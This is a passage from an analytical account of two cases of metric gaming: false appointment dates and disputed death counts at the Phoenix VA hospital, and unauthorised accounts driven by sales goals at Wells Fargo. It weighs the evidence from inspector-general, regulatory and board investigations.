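In September 2014 the Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency that protects government whistleblowers, announced settlements for Mitchell and two colleagues, the first under a new fast-track procedure agreed with VA. The Los Angeles Times (2014) reported that Paula Pedene, the hospital's former spokeswoman, had lost her duties and had to work in the basement library. According to PBS, Damian Reese, a program analyst, received poor reviews after he complained that the hospital's data made waits look shorter than they were. Clark (2014) noted in *Phoenix VA Whistleblowers Win an Undisclosed Settlement* that the settlement terms were not public.

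Reese's case is the most relevant to the false waiting times. Mitchell complained about unsafe emergency care, so the reprisal against her is better evidence of how managers treated critics than of what they knew about the figures.

The Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Helps Protect More VA Whistleblowers* (2015) reported that by April 2015 the office was examining about 110 retaliation claims from VA staff in 38 states and Washington, D.C. Publicity may have made staff more willing to complain, so the number does not prove that reprisals had become more common. The number of such cases has fluctuated since 2020, and GAO's *Whistleblowers* (2025) urged VA to monitor whether it keeps to the settlements it signs.

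Some warnings went directly to the hospital's director, Sharon Helman. In December 2013 a nurse emailed her that staff at one clinic made patients without appointments wait at least two hours as "punishment". The nurse had already told four nurse managers, reported being harassed afterward, and was resigning. VA OIG found that Helman told the two other leaders who had received the email not to send it to anyone until they had agreed how to address it. She may have wanted to contain the complaint, but a manager who meant to investigate it fairly might have given the same instruction.

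### Two objections in the summer of 2013

On 12 June 2013 an administrative assistant at the hospital saw a wall chart showing an average wait of 36.8 days for new patients. He knew of a veteran who had been waiting more than 60 days. He wrote to the head of scheduling and others that they should check the method before the director shared the numbers outside the hospital.

Three weeks later, Helman claimed "extraordinary" progress, and a program analyst, whom the inspector general did not name, objected in writing the same day. He said the reported waits were neither accurate nor ethical. A patient's appointment might be only 14 days away when a clerk created it, he wrote, but "we're making them wait 6-20 weeks to create that appointment".

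The analyst saw that the number was misleading, and he also thought the new system that improved it made care harder to get than the old one had. A veteran with a distant appointment could at least use some of the hospital's other services and try for a cancelled slot, but one with no appointment and no assigned doctor had to go through the emergency department or the triage team.

Someone forwarded his email to Helman, and the hospital held an ethics consultation on 11 July. Those present concluded that veterans might expect to be seen sooner than was possible. None of the hospital's five top managers attended, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Administrative Summary of Investigation* (2017), which describes the criminal inquiry into the scandal. The hospital said it had produced a booklet for new patients, but the investigators found that it had never fully carried out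 the recommendations.

### The claim of 40 deaths

Foote alleged that up to 40 veterans might have died while waiting, 22 of them on the wait list and 18 with a referral that nobody had acted on. Richard Griffin, the acting inspector general, complained that some 800 news reports had changed "potentially 40" to 40.

The figure was not exaggerated as a count of people who died while waiting. VA OIG identified 40 patients who died on the Electronic Wait List alone between April 2013 and April 2014. Its staff examined the records of 3,409 patients to find out whether waiting had harmed anyone. The patients' names came from official and unofficial lists, its hotline, Congress and the press.

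| Group | Patients | Of whom had died |
|---|---|---|
| All records examined | 3,409 | 293 |
| Clinically significant delay in care | 28 | 6 |
| Poor care unrelated to access or scheduling | 17 | 14 |

John Daigh, the doctor who led the medical review, told the committee that nobody could call 293 deaths too many or too few without knowing how ill the whole group had been. Some of the patients had other sources of care, and 35% had insurance besides VA coverage.

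The inspector general's staff wrote that they were "unable to conclusively assert" that a lack of timely care had caused the deaths. Delays could still have killed someone, even though the staff could not prove it. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six patients with significant delays would have had a 30% chance of surviving with prompt care. No doctor could say that delay had killed any particular one of them, but if the cases were independent, the chance that it killed at least one would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%.

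Mitchell told the committee that in at least five of the published cases she saw a strong actual or potential link between delayed or improper care and a death. One patient needed an implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart back into rhythm if it stops. He had waited four months without getting an appointment when his heart stopped. The inspector general's staff had written that the device "might have forestalled death", and Mitchell said it would have. Daigh replied that he did not know exactly why the man had died.

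This patient was not one of the six. The reviewers had found him through the wait list for a different clinic, so Daigh's team put him with the patients who had received poor care. The six therefore do not include everyone who died after waiting for treatment.

The review left out other patients altogether. Daigh agreed that he could not review anyone who had asked VA for care and died before being seen, because they had no medical record. Tim Huelskamp, a Republican member of the committee, said that such a death was itself proof that the delay had caused it. "We do not know how they died or why, nor do you," Griffin answered. He was correct, but without that information the review could not rule out harm among the people VA had served worst.

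### The disputed sentence

The committee's chairman, Jeff Miller, had found that the first draft the inspector general gave VA lacked the sentence about being unable to "conclusively assert" a link. Someone then leaked the finding before publication, and news outlets ran headlines saying that no deaths were related to long waits. Miller believed the leak came from VA and was meant to mislead. Foote called the report at best a whitewash and at worst "a feeble attempt at a coverup".

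Griffin replied that his staff had added the sentence on their own initiative. VA had asked him to remove several of the case reviews, and he had refused. On 22 July, nearly a week before VA received any draft, a senior colleague had written that if they could not attribute any deaths to the waits, they should say so. This note is good evidence that the idea began in Griffin's office, but it is not evidence of who leaked the finding.

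David Jolly, another Republican, asked whether waiting lists had contributed to veterans' deaths. Daigh said yes, while Griffin would say only that they may have. Daigh also admitted that the report nowhere stated that his team had been unable to rule out a contribution.

### Was there a secret list?

The list Foote called secret was the Electronic Wait List, which VA required hospitals to keep. He became suspicious because the hospital's own count was much higher than the one at headquarters. He told Congress that possible tampering with the reporting software was critical to proving a conspiracy.

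Computer specialists traced the gap to a single record from 21 May 2013, in which one field held the value −1. The record had stopped 1,046 entries from reaching the national database until the specialists removed it on 1 May 2014. One specialist thought sabotage was unlikely, because it would have taken extensive knowledge of the system, but could not say who had created the record or how. Foote also said the national figure had been wrong since the list began. The hospital started using the list in February 2013, so if he was right, the faulty record does not explain why the figure was wrong in the first three months.

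Another employee suspected a cover-up in progress. In April 2014 the inspector general's auditors asked for the automatic report of new patients who had requested an appointment. A supervisor ordered weekend overtime to work through it, and the employee feared that staff would book these patients, which would remove their names before the auditors saw them. The employee gave criminal investigators a separate copy. When they compared the two, the auditors' version had notes beside the names, but no names were missing, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Administrative Summary of Investigation* (2016). The supervisor had talked of "scrubbing" the report, by which he meant checking each patient's status. The employee's suspicion was reasonable, but comparing the copies showed that it was mistaken.

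The same supervisor said he had never seen the report before that month, and was shocked to find a veteran who had been waiting 477 days. Yet every year from 2010 to 2013 the hospital had told VA that schedulers checked the report daily. The head of scheduling admitted he had been neglectful in not knowing about it. If the managers were telling the truth, whoever made the statements to VA had not found out whether they were true. This is a kind of dishonesty, but it is different from hiding a list that one knows about.

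### What a million emails did not contain

On 12 May 2014 the inspector general's criminal investigators opened a full inquiry into whether anyone had deliberately kept a secret list or manipulated the figures. The FBI joined later that month and took the lead. Altogether the inspector general's staff conducted 292 interviews with 237 current and former employees. They also searched:

- about 1,035,000 emails and other files, taken from 24 employees
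- 86,000 messages from VA's internal system, with 69,000 associated files
- 85,000 files from private email accounts
- 365 boxes of paper
- 26 hours of recorded meetings

The VA Office of Inspector General reported that none of these reviews disclosed intentional misconduct over the list or the figures.

The material had gaps. The internal messages of two of the hospital's top managers and the head of scheduling were no longer available. The paper documents came from bins where staff were asked to preserve anything relevant, so anyone with something to hide could have left it out.

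A bigger reason for caution is that 13 schedulers admitted changing dates, yet the searches had not shown that to be intentional misconduct either. Several said they received the instructions in a meeting, by telephone or directly from a supervisor. If spoken orders could produce false dates at several clinics, an order from higher up might also have left nothing in writing. Starting from even odds of a scheme, finding no written trace lowers its probability to 9% if a scheme would leave one 90% of the time, but only to 44% if it would leave one 20% of the time.

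In a recording of an April 2012 meeting, Helman told supervisors that at another VA hospital she had heard staff telling veterans to call back because there was no appointment within a couple of weeks. She called this unethical, asked to be told if it happened in Phoenix and said she had a real issue with covering it up. She had no investigators to impress at the time, so this is some evidence that she meant it. It also shows that she knew how a hospital could hide a long wait, a year before her own staff were keeping new patients' requests on paper.

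### How the printouts piled up

When the hospital introduced the Electronic Wait List in early 2013, clinics sent the project's leader patients' names on scraps of paper. She could not read the handwriting, so she asked for printed screenshots. In April, after doctors complained of mistakes, the hospital stopped its telephone helpline from booking appointments, and the helpline's printouts began to collect in a drawer.

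A clinic supervisor who was also training and managing schedulers took over entering the names. In September or October 2013 the department lost about 23 scheduling staff. "Without additional support I am lost on how to manage this," the supervisor wrote on 4 October. Colleagues arranged a meeting for 23 October, but a week after that date she was still waiting for a meeting to plan the work. The project leader recalled a month at the end of the year when nobody worked on the list, although doctors had open appointments.

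In March 2014 the helpline began emailing scans of the screenshots. Nobody told the supervisor, and she left the emails unopened for six weeks. On 2 May she printed about 600 screenshots, and two weeks later she found a folder with 70 more.

These emails are much better evidence of disorder than of a plan. Someone running a secret list would not usually ask managers for more staff to clear it. The head of scheduling and two of his colleagues acknowledged knowing that she was overwhelmed, and two of the three also knew of long delays in entering names. So they knew that patients were waiting unrecorded, but this does not show that they wanted it.

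The clerk who entered most of the names said that she shredded each printout once the patient was on the list. Shredding them looks worse because no paper remained to show that the person had been waiting earlier, but the printouts were full of personal details and she had already copied what the list needed. They also did not show when the veteran had called, so she recorded each wait as starting the day before she typed in the name. That erased the earlier wait whether or not she kept the printout. When the supervisor dealt with the 600 emailed requests, which had dates, she told staff to count from those dates. The investigation had begun by then, so this is only weak evidence of how she would have acted earlier.

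The clerk said the project leader had told her not to book anyone from the list unless she could find an appointment within two weeks, so that the hospital would meet its goal. Patients she could not place in time stayed on the list. Her account contradicts the assurance that Burke, the chief of primary care, had received.

The investigators concluded that the false dates and the delays in getting onto the list were separate problems, and that the manipulation affected only the figures. That may be true of the desired date. But if the clerk was right, the goal for new patients also affected which veterans got appointments.

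### Thirteen schedulers and five supervisors

All 13 schedulers said supervisors had told them to change desired dates. They named six supervisors. One had died, and the other five denied deliberately giving improper instructions.

Some schedulers understood what they were doing. One said that he and his colleagues thought this was cheating because it suggested that a veteran could be seen at any time. Another was told by her supervisor that she was on a "hit list" of people whose appointments showed waits over 14 days. Several feared a reprimand. One man who stopped changing dates received only a verbal warning, so the punishment may have been milder than people feared.

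Other testimony suggests real confusion. One scheduler recalled an order to keep waits below 14 days unless there was a valid reason, such as a lack of free appointments. She took this to mean that she should fix every long wait. Three schedulers said that a clinic leader had told them to change dates, but in October 2013 she had emailed her staff that "the true wait time must remain untouched". She sent the email after a scheduler complained, so it supports her account of what she wanted from then on but is weak evidence of what she wanted in the months before.

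Two of the accused, the overwhelmed supervisor and a senior scheduler who worked with her, described a rule they had thought was honest. If a veteran asked to come the next day, turned down several openings and accepted one 25 days later, they believed the desired date should be the day he accepted, giving a wait of zero, because the clinic could have seen him sooner. If the clinic had no earlier openings, the 25-day wait should be recorded. The supervisor said she wanted waits caused by a lack of openings on record so that the hospital would get more resources.

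This broke VA's rules, but it is not absurd. It measures whether the clinic had room, and someone who only wanted better numbers would have had no reason to leave the longest waits unchanged. But one scheduler said the senior scheduler told her to put the desired date 10 to 14 days before the appointment. Applied honestly, the rule would have produced a wait of zero. A wait of 10 to 14 days makes sense mainly as a way to meet the target without looking suspicious. Either she misunderstood him or his explanation was incomplete.

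That scheduler had also worked under another of the accused supervisors. She had learned at a different VA hospital to enter the appointment date as the desired date, and she said this supervisor told her it was "cheating" and taught her the correct method. Two others on his staff said that in 2013 he told them to change dates. If all three were right, he knew the rule and later told staff to break it, which was not an honest mistake. He denied telling anyone to manipulate wait times, though he said he knew several ways to get around the target.

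Schedulers could reduce their own blame by saying that supervisors had told them to make the changes, and supervisors could lose their jobs by agreeing. Still, the schedulers were admitting to misconduct, and it is unlikely that all 13 invented an instruction. The investigators attributed the changes to a confusing measure, poor training, miscommunication and habits common throughout VA. They found no "intentional, coordinated scheme by management". None of the schedulers said that the head of scheduling had directly told them to shorten waits improperly, and the supervisors did not blame anyone above them.

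In 2014 VA OIG had concluded that executives and senior clinical staff were aware of improper scheduling by their subordinates. The later finding is consistent with this, because a manager may know of a practice and tolerate it without ordering it.

### The email to the whole department

On 3 November 2012, the chief of one of the hospital's medical services emailed the doctors in his department about desired dates. He told them to give an exact date for the next visit and to choose a new one if the clerk could not find an appointment within two weeks of it. If a doctor wanted a patient back on 1 March but the first available appointment was on 20 April, the desired date would move to April and the recorded wait would be short.

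When investigators asked him about this in August 2014, he said he would never have emailed the whole department if he had thought it was gaming. He had believed the head of scheduling was explaining the correct method, and remembered him pointing to a passage in a big manual. He had found the method "a little screwy" but easier to go along with.

The argument has some force, because people who expect trouble usually avoid creating evidence and witnesses, and he sent written instructions to dozens of colleagues. He also copied in the head of scheduling and a senior hospital manager. The head of scheduling told investigators that he had asked for exact dates but had never told anyone to change them afterwards. His summary of their meeting, sent the next day, mentions only exact dates. But he had received the first email by then, and he did not correct it there.

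The service chief sent the email to doctors under pressure to meet the same target and to managers who wanted them to meet it, but not to patients or the inspector general. His openness with these recipients is good evidence that he did not expect them to object, but weaker evidence that he thought the new dates reflected what patients needed.

Three days later, another service chief emailed the instruction to other specialists and told them that the policy was not open to debate. "The metric has to be met," he wrote, regardless of what anyone thought of its value. He later told investigators that he considered the target an administrative hassle.

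This man told his colleagues in an email that he doubted the number was worth anything but that they should meet it anyway, so he had not mistaken it for the goal. He may have believed that the method was allowed, and so may not have known that he was breaking a rule. But his email shows that people can be open about raising a number they do not believe in, as long as they think everyone who matters wants it raised.

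In the earlier invented example, 40% of employees who knew and 90% of those who did not acted openly, so seeing an employee act openly lowered the probability that they knew from 50% to 31%. If 80% of those who knew would act openly in a department like this one, that probability falls only to 47%.

The senior manager who was copied in told investigators that he did not read the first email as deliberate manipulation, and that he probably should have replied to the second to clarify it. One clinic chief passed the instruction on to her staff. Another said she had told the service chief that she could not follow it for her procedures.

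### How much the target mattered to the director

The VA Office of Inspector General concluded that waiting times played a minimal role in managers' ratings and bonuses, which weakens the allegation that managers falsified waits to earn bonuses. In Helman's appraisal, access to care came mainly under one of the five parts of the "results" section. That section counted for 50% of her rating in fiscal year 2012 and 40% in 2013, so if the five parts had equal weight, access made up roughly 10% of her rating in 2012 and 8% in 2013.

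The percentages may understate how much the target mattered to Helman, who chose access as the hospital's main goal and made it prominent in her self-assessment. Doctors also had performance pay at stake. In February 2013 Burke warned a colleague that one doctor seemed to be leaving most of his 8 a.m. appointments unused, and called this "a red flag". A scheduler told VA OIG that nurses and doctors had her cancel appointments to create openings. According to the 2017 summary, however, investigators found no evidence that any doctor manipulated this measure.

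The regional director, who rated Helman, said she had always told hospital directors that she cared about access, not numbers. She did not believe Helman was gaming the system, partly because VA's national data generally agreed with Helman's self-assessment. But the national data came from the same entries that schedulers had been changing, so comparing the two could not have exposed the changes.

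### Prosecutors and the director's dismissal

By September 2014 the Justice Department had declined to prosecute 17 cases of possible crimes by VA employees that the inspector general had referred to it. Griffin told the House committee that in some cases there was no proof that changing the data had led to a death. In others, prosecutors thought that VA had tolerated the practice for so many years that they could not show anyone had knowingly and willingly committed a crime.

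The 2017 summary of the Phoenix inquiry ends its account of the outcome with the inspector general's referral of the case to VA's Office of Accountability Review on 3 November 2016. It doesn't include any decision by prosecutors.

VA had proposed to dismiss Helman in May 2014 for failing to provide oversight, and it removed her later that year. In December, administrative judge Stephen Mish upheld the dismissal, largely because she had accepted more than $13,000 in gifts from a lobbyist and failed to report them, according to Government Executive's *Judge Upholds Firing of VA Exec* (2014). He rejected the charge that her lack of oversight had contributed to the false waiting lists. Courthouse News reported his reasoning that an agency had to "connect the dots of fault" from subordinates up to the manager, and that VA had not tried to do so. VA had therefore failed to prove that Helman knew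 her staff were lying about waits, but the judge did not find that she was unaware of it. A federal appeals court later sent the case for review to the full Merit Systems Protection Board, which upheld her removal in *Helman v. Department of Veterans Affairs*.

Lance Robinson, the hospital's associate director, spent two years on administrative leave and returned to work in January 2016. VA proposed his removal a second time that March and then dismissed him. The board upheld his dismissal too, according to the Federal Circuit's *Robinson v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2019). The board found that he had been negligent in his duties, a charge that did not require proof that he intended to deceive anyone.

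## Wells Fargo branches: accounts that customers had not asked for

A patient in Phoenix would not normally learn what date a clerk had typed into the scheduling system. A bank customer is more likely to discover a false sale, because a card may arrive in the post or a fee may appear on a statement. Wells Fargo employees who opened accounts without permission therefore risked being caught by customers as well as by the bank's own checkers.

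The *Consent Order* (2016) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, describes the main practices. Wells Fargo accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the Independent Directors of the Board of Wells Fargo, gives more detail about the branches. The directors' lawyers mostly interviewed senior managers and relied largely on the bank's own investigation files for branch staff. In February 2020 the bank signed the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, in which it admitted a long statement of facts and agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil cases.

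### Products per household

Cross-selling means selling more products to existing customers. Wells Fargo told investors that this was the foundation of its business, and every year it reported its progress using a "cross-sell metric", the average number of accounts and products per household at its branches. A household with a checking account, a savings account, a debit card and online bill payment counted as four. At the end of 2013 the average was 6.16. The San Fernando Valley Sun reported that when the city of Los Angeles sued the bank in 2015, the city's lawyers alleged that the bank's goal was at least six per customer, with plans to raise it to eight.

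The bank said publicly that it started with what the customer needed. If it had, the product count would have been a fair proxy for good service, since a family that chooses to buy six products from one bank is probably satisfied with it. But the count rises just as much when a customer takes a second checking account and never uses it, or when a banker opens one without asking.

The false accounts had little effect on the published average number of products per household. Consultants working for the Independent Directors removed every unfunded deposit account from the figures for 2011 to 2015, along with every deposit account and credit card that the bank had flagged as possibly unauthorised, and the average fell by at most 0.04. One reason is that the bank usually closed empty accounts within 90 days. Unused debit cards and bill payment services, however, could stay in the count for up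 to four years. The Department of Justice noted that as many as 10% of the products counted had gone unused for a year. That is about 0.6 products per household, though customers may have agreed to many of them.

### How the goals reached a branch

Leaders of the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches, set annual sales plans. Managers called them "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Each region divided its goal among its branches, and each banker had a personal scorecard that the bank updated daily. "Motivator" reports ranked regions and districts against each other.

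In Arizona, staff started the day with a "morning huddle" about the previous day's sales, and district managers were encouraged to call branches several times a day. In Los Angeles, district managers dressed in costumes and formed a "gauntlet", and each manager ran down it to a whiteboard to report a sales figure. Shelley Freeman, who ran the region until 2009, once emailed staff that they had reached 99% of their product goal and added, "I hate numbers that start with 9!"

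Bonuses depended partly on how many products a banker sold per day. In early 2012 a banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 for the quarter, and one who averaged eleven could earn $500. Over a quarter of about 60 working days, the second banker made about 120 more sales for an extra $250, or roughly $2 a sale. A banker just short of a threshold had more to gain from one extra sale, but the bonus was still a small reward for forging a signature.

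Fear of the consequences of missing a goal probably mattered more than bonuses, as it did in Atlanta. After 2010, sales goals also affected performance ratings, and witnesses told the directors' lawyers that managers sometimes moved or fired people who missed them. The lawyers could not establish how often this happened. Employees whom the bank investigated mentioned pressure far more often than bonuses. They had a reason to prefer that explanation, but the small size of the bonuses makes it more believable.

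Wells Fargo based each year's plan on the previous year's inflated figures, as Atlanta did with its test targets. At Wells Fargo, those figures included accounts that staff called "junk".

### What the bank called "gaming"

Wells Fargo itself called much of this conduct "gaming". In a 2004 memorandum, an internal investigator defined gaming as manipulating or misrepresenting sales to earn pay or meet goals. This covers falsified sales, but it does not clearly cover talking a customer into a useless account, since that sale took place. The definition also made the bank sound like the victim. For years, many of the bank's lawyers and managers thought that gaming meant cheating the bonus scheme and did not harm customers.

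The simplest practice was to open a checking or savings account using the details of an existing customer who had not asked for one. Some employees forged the customer's signature on the opening documents. The customer never saw these documents, so the forgery was meant to deceive the bank's quality-assurance staff, who inspected customers' identification and signatures. Bankers also collected applications at workplaces and events, where customers did not have to complete the paperwork in a branch. One banker said her manager had told her to open such accounts and confirm the customer's consent afterwards.

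An unauthorised account would normally be empty, and the bank tracked the share of new accounts that received more than a trivial deposit. That share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, and from 2010 a low share could reduce a district manager's bonus. Some employees responded with "simulated funding". They moved money into the new account from another of the customer's accounts, or deposited their own money and then withdrew it. They hid the transfer from the customer, and the bank did not know that the customer had played no part in it.

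Employees also applied for credit cards in customers' names. They ordered debit cards and made up personal identification numbers (PINs) to activate them. They did this because the bank rewarded them for enrolling customers in online banking, which required a working PIN. According to Retirement Income Journal's *Wells Fargo used “pernicious” and “illegal” sales tactics*, the city's lawyers called this "pinning" and said it let employees impersonate customers on the bank's computers. To complete the enrolment, some employees entered email addresses that did not belong to the customer.

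Employees received credit for bill payment only after the customer had made a payment, so they encouraged customers to make a token one. These customers knew about the service and the payment, but the bank could not see that they had no plans to use the service again.

In "sandbagging", an employee held back a sale until a later period. January had higher daily goals and a special sales campaign, so bankers delayed opening accounts that customers had requested in December. The figures then showed real sales in the wrong month. The city's lawyers alleged that employees also stockpiled applications without securing them, and often added unauthorised accounts when they processed them. The banker knew that the customer was waiting to improve the sales count. The bank did not know when the customer had asked, and a customer who assumed the account was already open did not know about the delay.

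The bank treated a deposit, a PIN or a payment as a sign that the customer wanted the product, and in most of these practices employees supplied that sign themselves. An employee who did this probably understood what the sign was meant to show, which is evidence against sincere metric fixation. But someone under pressure may also come to see a $100 deposit as just another requirement to meet.

### False telephone numbers

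The Department of Justice found that millions of accounts belonging to customers who did not work for Wells Fargo listed a Wells Fargo email address, a generic false telephone number, or the address of a branch or an employee's home. In some cases employees had altered the contact details so that customers would not find out about unauthorised accounts.

In other cases, employees falsified phone numbers to stop the bank's satisfaction survey from reaching customers who might give less than a perfect score. One branch manager did this and told her staff to do the same, which led to the deletion of at least 192 customers' numbers. A banker might falsify a number even when the customer had agreed to the account, if the customer had complained about the queue. A false number is therefore good evidence that the banker feared what the customer would say, but weaker evidence that the account was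 unauthorised.

A telephone survey is a less likely reason for an employee to enter a false postal address, because the main effect is to send the customer's letters and cards to someone else. Some addresses that look false have an innocent explanation, such as when the customer is a relative who lives with an employee.

John Stumpf, then the chief executive, wrote in a May 2015 email that about two thirds of the people dismissed for gaming had been "gaming the monitoring of the system, i.e. changing phone numbers". This is hard to reconcile with the bank's records, in which 39% of allegations between 2008 and early 2016 were about selling without the customer's consent. However, the records count allegations rather than dismissals, and Stumpf later could not remember whether his email was about the whole branch network or only Los Angeles.

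The concealment also left traces. In 2013, staff who monitored sales quality noticed unusual patterns in account funding and in changes to telephone numbers in the Los Angeles area. The bank opened an investigation and dismissed employees. The Los Angeles Times began to report on the practices that autumn.

### What one account was worth and what it cost

Suppose a customer has $140 in a checking account. A banker opens a savings account in the customer's name without asking and moves $100 into it, the amount the bank once required before crediting the sale. The account counts as funded, the banker's scorecard for the day shows one more sale, and the household's product count goes up by one. If the banker also orders a debit card and enrols the customer in online banking, those count as sales too.

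If the banker returns the $100 the next day and closes the account, the customer may lose nothing and never notice. But if a $60 payment comes due while only $40 is left, the checking account is overdrawn. With a $35 overdraft fee and a $5 monthly fee on the savings account (both invented amounts), the customer pays $40 for an account they did not know they had.

Most customers paid no fee. The CFPB recorded that about 85,000 of 1,534,280 suspect deposit accounts, or 6%, had incurred fees, which totaled about $2 million, or roughly $24 per account charged. About 14,000 of the suspect credit cards had incurred $403,145 in fees, an average of $29 each. These amounts leave out other harm. For example, a credit application that a customer did not make can damage their credit record, which can raise the cost of a later loan. A $142 million class-action settlement included compensation for higher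 borrowing costs.

An employee who put the money back could easily have believed they had done no harm. Until the city sued in 2015, even the bank's managers and lawyers had not recognised that simulated funding could cost customers fees.

### Two million accounts, then three and a half million

Nobody knows how many accounts employees opened without permission. The consultants who estimated the number could not ask millions of customers, so they looked for patterns of use, such as a transfer into a new account followed by no further activity.

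| | Estimate of September 2016 | Estimate of August 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Period in which the accounts opened | May 2011 to July 2015 | January 2009 to September 2016 |
| Accounts reviewed | 93.5 million | More than 165 million |
| Possibly unauthorised | About 2.1 million | About 3.5 million |
| Of these, accounts with fees or charges | About 99,000, later raised to 130,000 | About 190,000 |

The first estimate combined the 1,534,280 deposit accounts with 565,443 applications for credit cards. The bank extended the review after customers complained about earlier years, according to Fox Business' *Wells Fargo's Sales-Scandal Tally Grows to Around 3.5 Million Accounts*. The Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo’s estimate for unauthorized accounts jumps 67%, to 3.5 million* (2017) presented the result as a steep increase. About a third of the increase came from a revised method, which raised the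 count for the original period to 2.55 million, and the other 981,000 came from the added years.

About 2.7% of the accounts from the original period were suspect under the revised method, compared with about 1.4% of those from the added years. This fits the other evidence that the problem was worst in the early 2010s, when goals were hardest to meet.

Wells Fargo (2017) argued that its estimate probably included accounts that customers had authorised, because an account that a customer opened and forgot shows the same pattern as one the customer never knew about. The bank said the same of another 528,000 enrolments in online bill payment, which the consultants had flagged because they showed a single minimal payment.

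The estimate also misses some accounts. It begins in 2009, although the bank was firing people for gaming long before then. Staff of the California State Assembly Banking and Finance Committee (2017) asked whether anyone was trying to measure the earlier harm. The estimate covers checking and savings accounts, credit cards and credit lines, but not debit cards, the largest category in the cross-sell metric. If a customer found an unauthorised account and decided to use it, the account would look normal. In 2020 the bank admitted only that it had opened "millions" of unauthorised or fraudulent accounts and products since 2002.

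None of these figures was meant to count accounts that customers agreed to but did not need. In its 2016 order, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, listed selling unwanted accounts and opening unauthorised ones as separate problems.

### The dismissals

Between January 2011 and March 2016 Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees for improper sales practices. From 2011 to 2016 it referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation, and thousands of others received a lesser punishment or resigned before their cases ended. Almost all of those who lost their jobs worked in branches. The most senior person to leave after such an investigation between 2011 and 2015 was an area president, two levels above a branch manager.

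Wells Fargo's investigators handled 63 gaming cases in 2000 and expected 680 in 2004, with dismissals rising from 21 to 223. In 2002 they found that almost an entire branch in Fort Collins, Colorado, had gamed a sales promotion. Employees had claimed false credit for referring customers and issued debit cards without consent, and tellers said that managers had told them to make the referrals or had supported the practice. With so many people involved, staff are very unlikely to have hidden it from each other. The bank's insurance against employee fraud would normally have required it to dismiss everyone involved, which would have removed most of the branch's tellers and bankers. After several people had left, the bank persuaded its insurer to make an exception for the rest.

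Dismissals and resignations reached 447 in the last quarter of 2013. Newspaper coverage and closer monitoring may explain part of that peak, since both make people more likely to report or detect gaming.

These figures include only the people the bank caught. In January 2020 the OCC alleged that hundreds of thousands of employees had taken part over 14 years, but its final decisions in January 2025 referred to thousands. The division dismissed about 1,000 people a year, or 1% of its staff, so it had roughly 100,000 employees at a time. If a third of them left each year, as happened in the early 2010s, about half a million people would have worked there over the 14 years. The 2020 allegation would then cover a large share of them.

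### What branch employees understood

Lawyers for the Independent Directors read 1,341 files on employees who had been dismissed or resigned. They chose the files to include many managers, so the employees in them are not typical of branch staff. Most had admitted the misconduct when the bank questioned them.

Employees who forged signatures or opened accounts in secret knew that the sales were false. Most of them probably also knew that gaming was against the rules, because the bank ran a training programme on it after 2002. Some saw gaming as a way to help colleagues. One branch manager said he had often ordered unauthorised debit cards so that his bankers could reach their targets.

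Orders were often indirect. One employee recalled that "everyone was aware of what was implied" when a manager said late in the day that the branch still needed a certain number of accounts. A district manager told a new recruit to do whatever it took to meet the numbers "unless it was downright unethical". Employees accused a district manager of explicitly ordering misconduct in only nine of the files, though junior staff accused their branch managers more often. Employees had an obvious motive to blame a manager, but a manager who wanted false sales also had a good reason not to ask for them explicitly.

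Employees had less to hide when they sold customers products they did not need, because the customers had agreed and the accounts were real. The Department of Justice found that employees had knowingly persuaded people to open accounts they did not want or intend to use. Some employees sold to their own families. One branch manager's husband, two daughters, brother and father had 81 accounts between them, including 24 for a teenage daughter.

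Other sales of this kind are harder to judge. In Arizona, managers taught staff to sell a customer several accounts on the same day. One manager reported that some colleagues felt uneasy because "it feels as though they are manipulating the sales system". These colleagues seem to have noticed the gap between the sales count and the goal it was meant to serve, even though their managers approved of the method and no customer had been deceived about the number of accounts. An East Coast branch manager had learned on the West Coast to describe debit cards as "coming with" an account. That is misleading if the customer could have refused the card, but a new banker who learned the phrase from a manager may have thought it was true.

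Some employees probably also sincerely believed that more products served the customer. The bank constantly said so, and because at least 30% of staff left each year, many bankers were new and had little training. Some unused accounts were honest mistakes too. In a 2012 email, a member of the planning staff compared them to bread makers, which people buy with good intentions and never use, but admitted that they would be hard to tell from accounts that a banker should never have sold. Even when account quality was at its worst, more than three quarters of new accounts received a deposit. Employees faked some of those deposits, but many customers must have wanted what they bought.

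The dismissal files cannot show how many employees sincerely believed in what they were selling, because they mostly cover people who had something to hide. A banker who persuaded a willing customer to take a fifth account had usually broken no rule that investigators were checking, and the bank did not add "unnecessary accounts" to its list of offences until 2015.

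## Wells Fargo's managers: ethics-line reports and what the board was told

Every year Wells Fargo dismissed branch employees for gaming their sales goals, so its senior managers knew that it happened. It is less clear whether they understood how common it was, or that the goals encouraged it. Most of what they knew came from the bank's investigators, regional managers and employees who called the EthicsLine, the bank's hotline for reporting misconduct.

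### Early warnings

After the Fort Collins case in 2002, the Community Bank set up a task force, which decided to teach staff about gaming "and then hold them strictly accountable". In August 2004 a manager in the bank's investigations unit wrote that employees felt they could not meet their goals without gaming, and that they cheated because they feared losing their jobs. Two similar banks had sharply reduced such dismissals by changing their sales schemes. The manager recommended that Wells Fargo consider reducing or abolishing individual goals and stop threatening to dismiss people who missed them.

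The chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and several human resources managers received this report. The Independent Directors of the Board of Wells Fargo found no evidence that it went any higher. That December a task force sent Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, a memorandum about its work that left out the investigators' conclusions.

Tolstedt may never have seen those conclusions, but she made a similar point in an email to John Stumpf, the future chief executive, that same year. She wrote that a bank that rewarded staff for "sales per day alone" was "asking for trouble", because it would get accounts of little value. She wanted to balance product counts against profit. She clearly understood then that the number of products was not the same as good service.

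One internal investigator called gaming a "growing plague" in 2004 and another said it was "spiraling out of control", according to InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo pays $3 billion to settle federal probes*. In 2011 the bank dismissed 13 bankers and tellers at a California branch for claiming false credit for referrals. The dismissed employees wrote to Stumpf that their managers had condoned this and that it was happening across the division. They had an obvious reason to blame their managers, but a project team that began work that year found much the same cause as the 2004 report: some managers rated employees on sales alone, which made the employees afraid of losing their jobs. The team's leader recommended orally that the division stop raising its goals. The division lowered them slightly for 2013.

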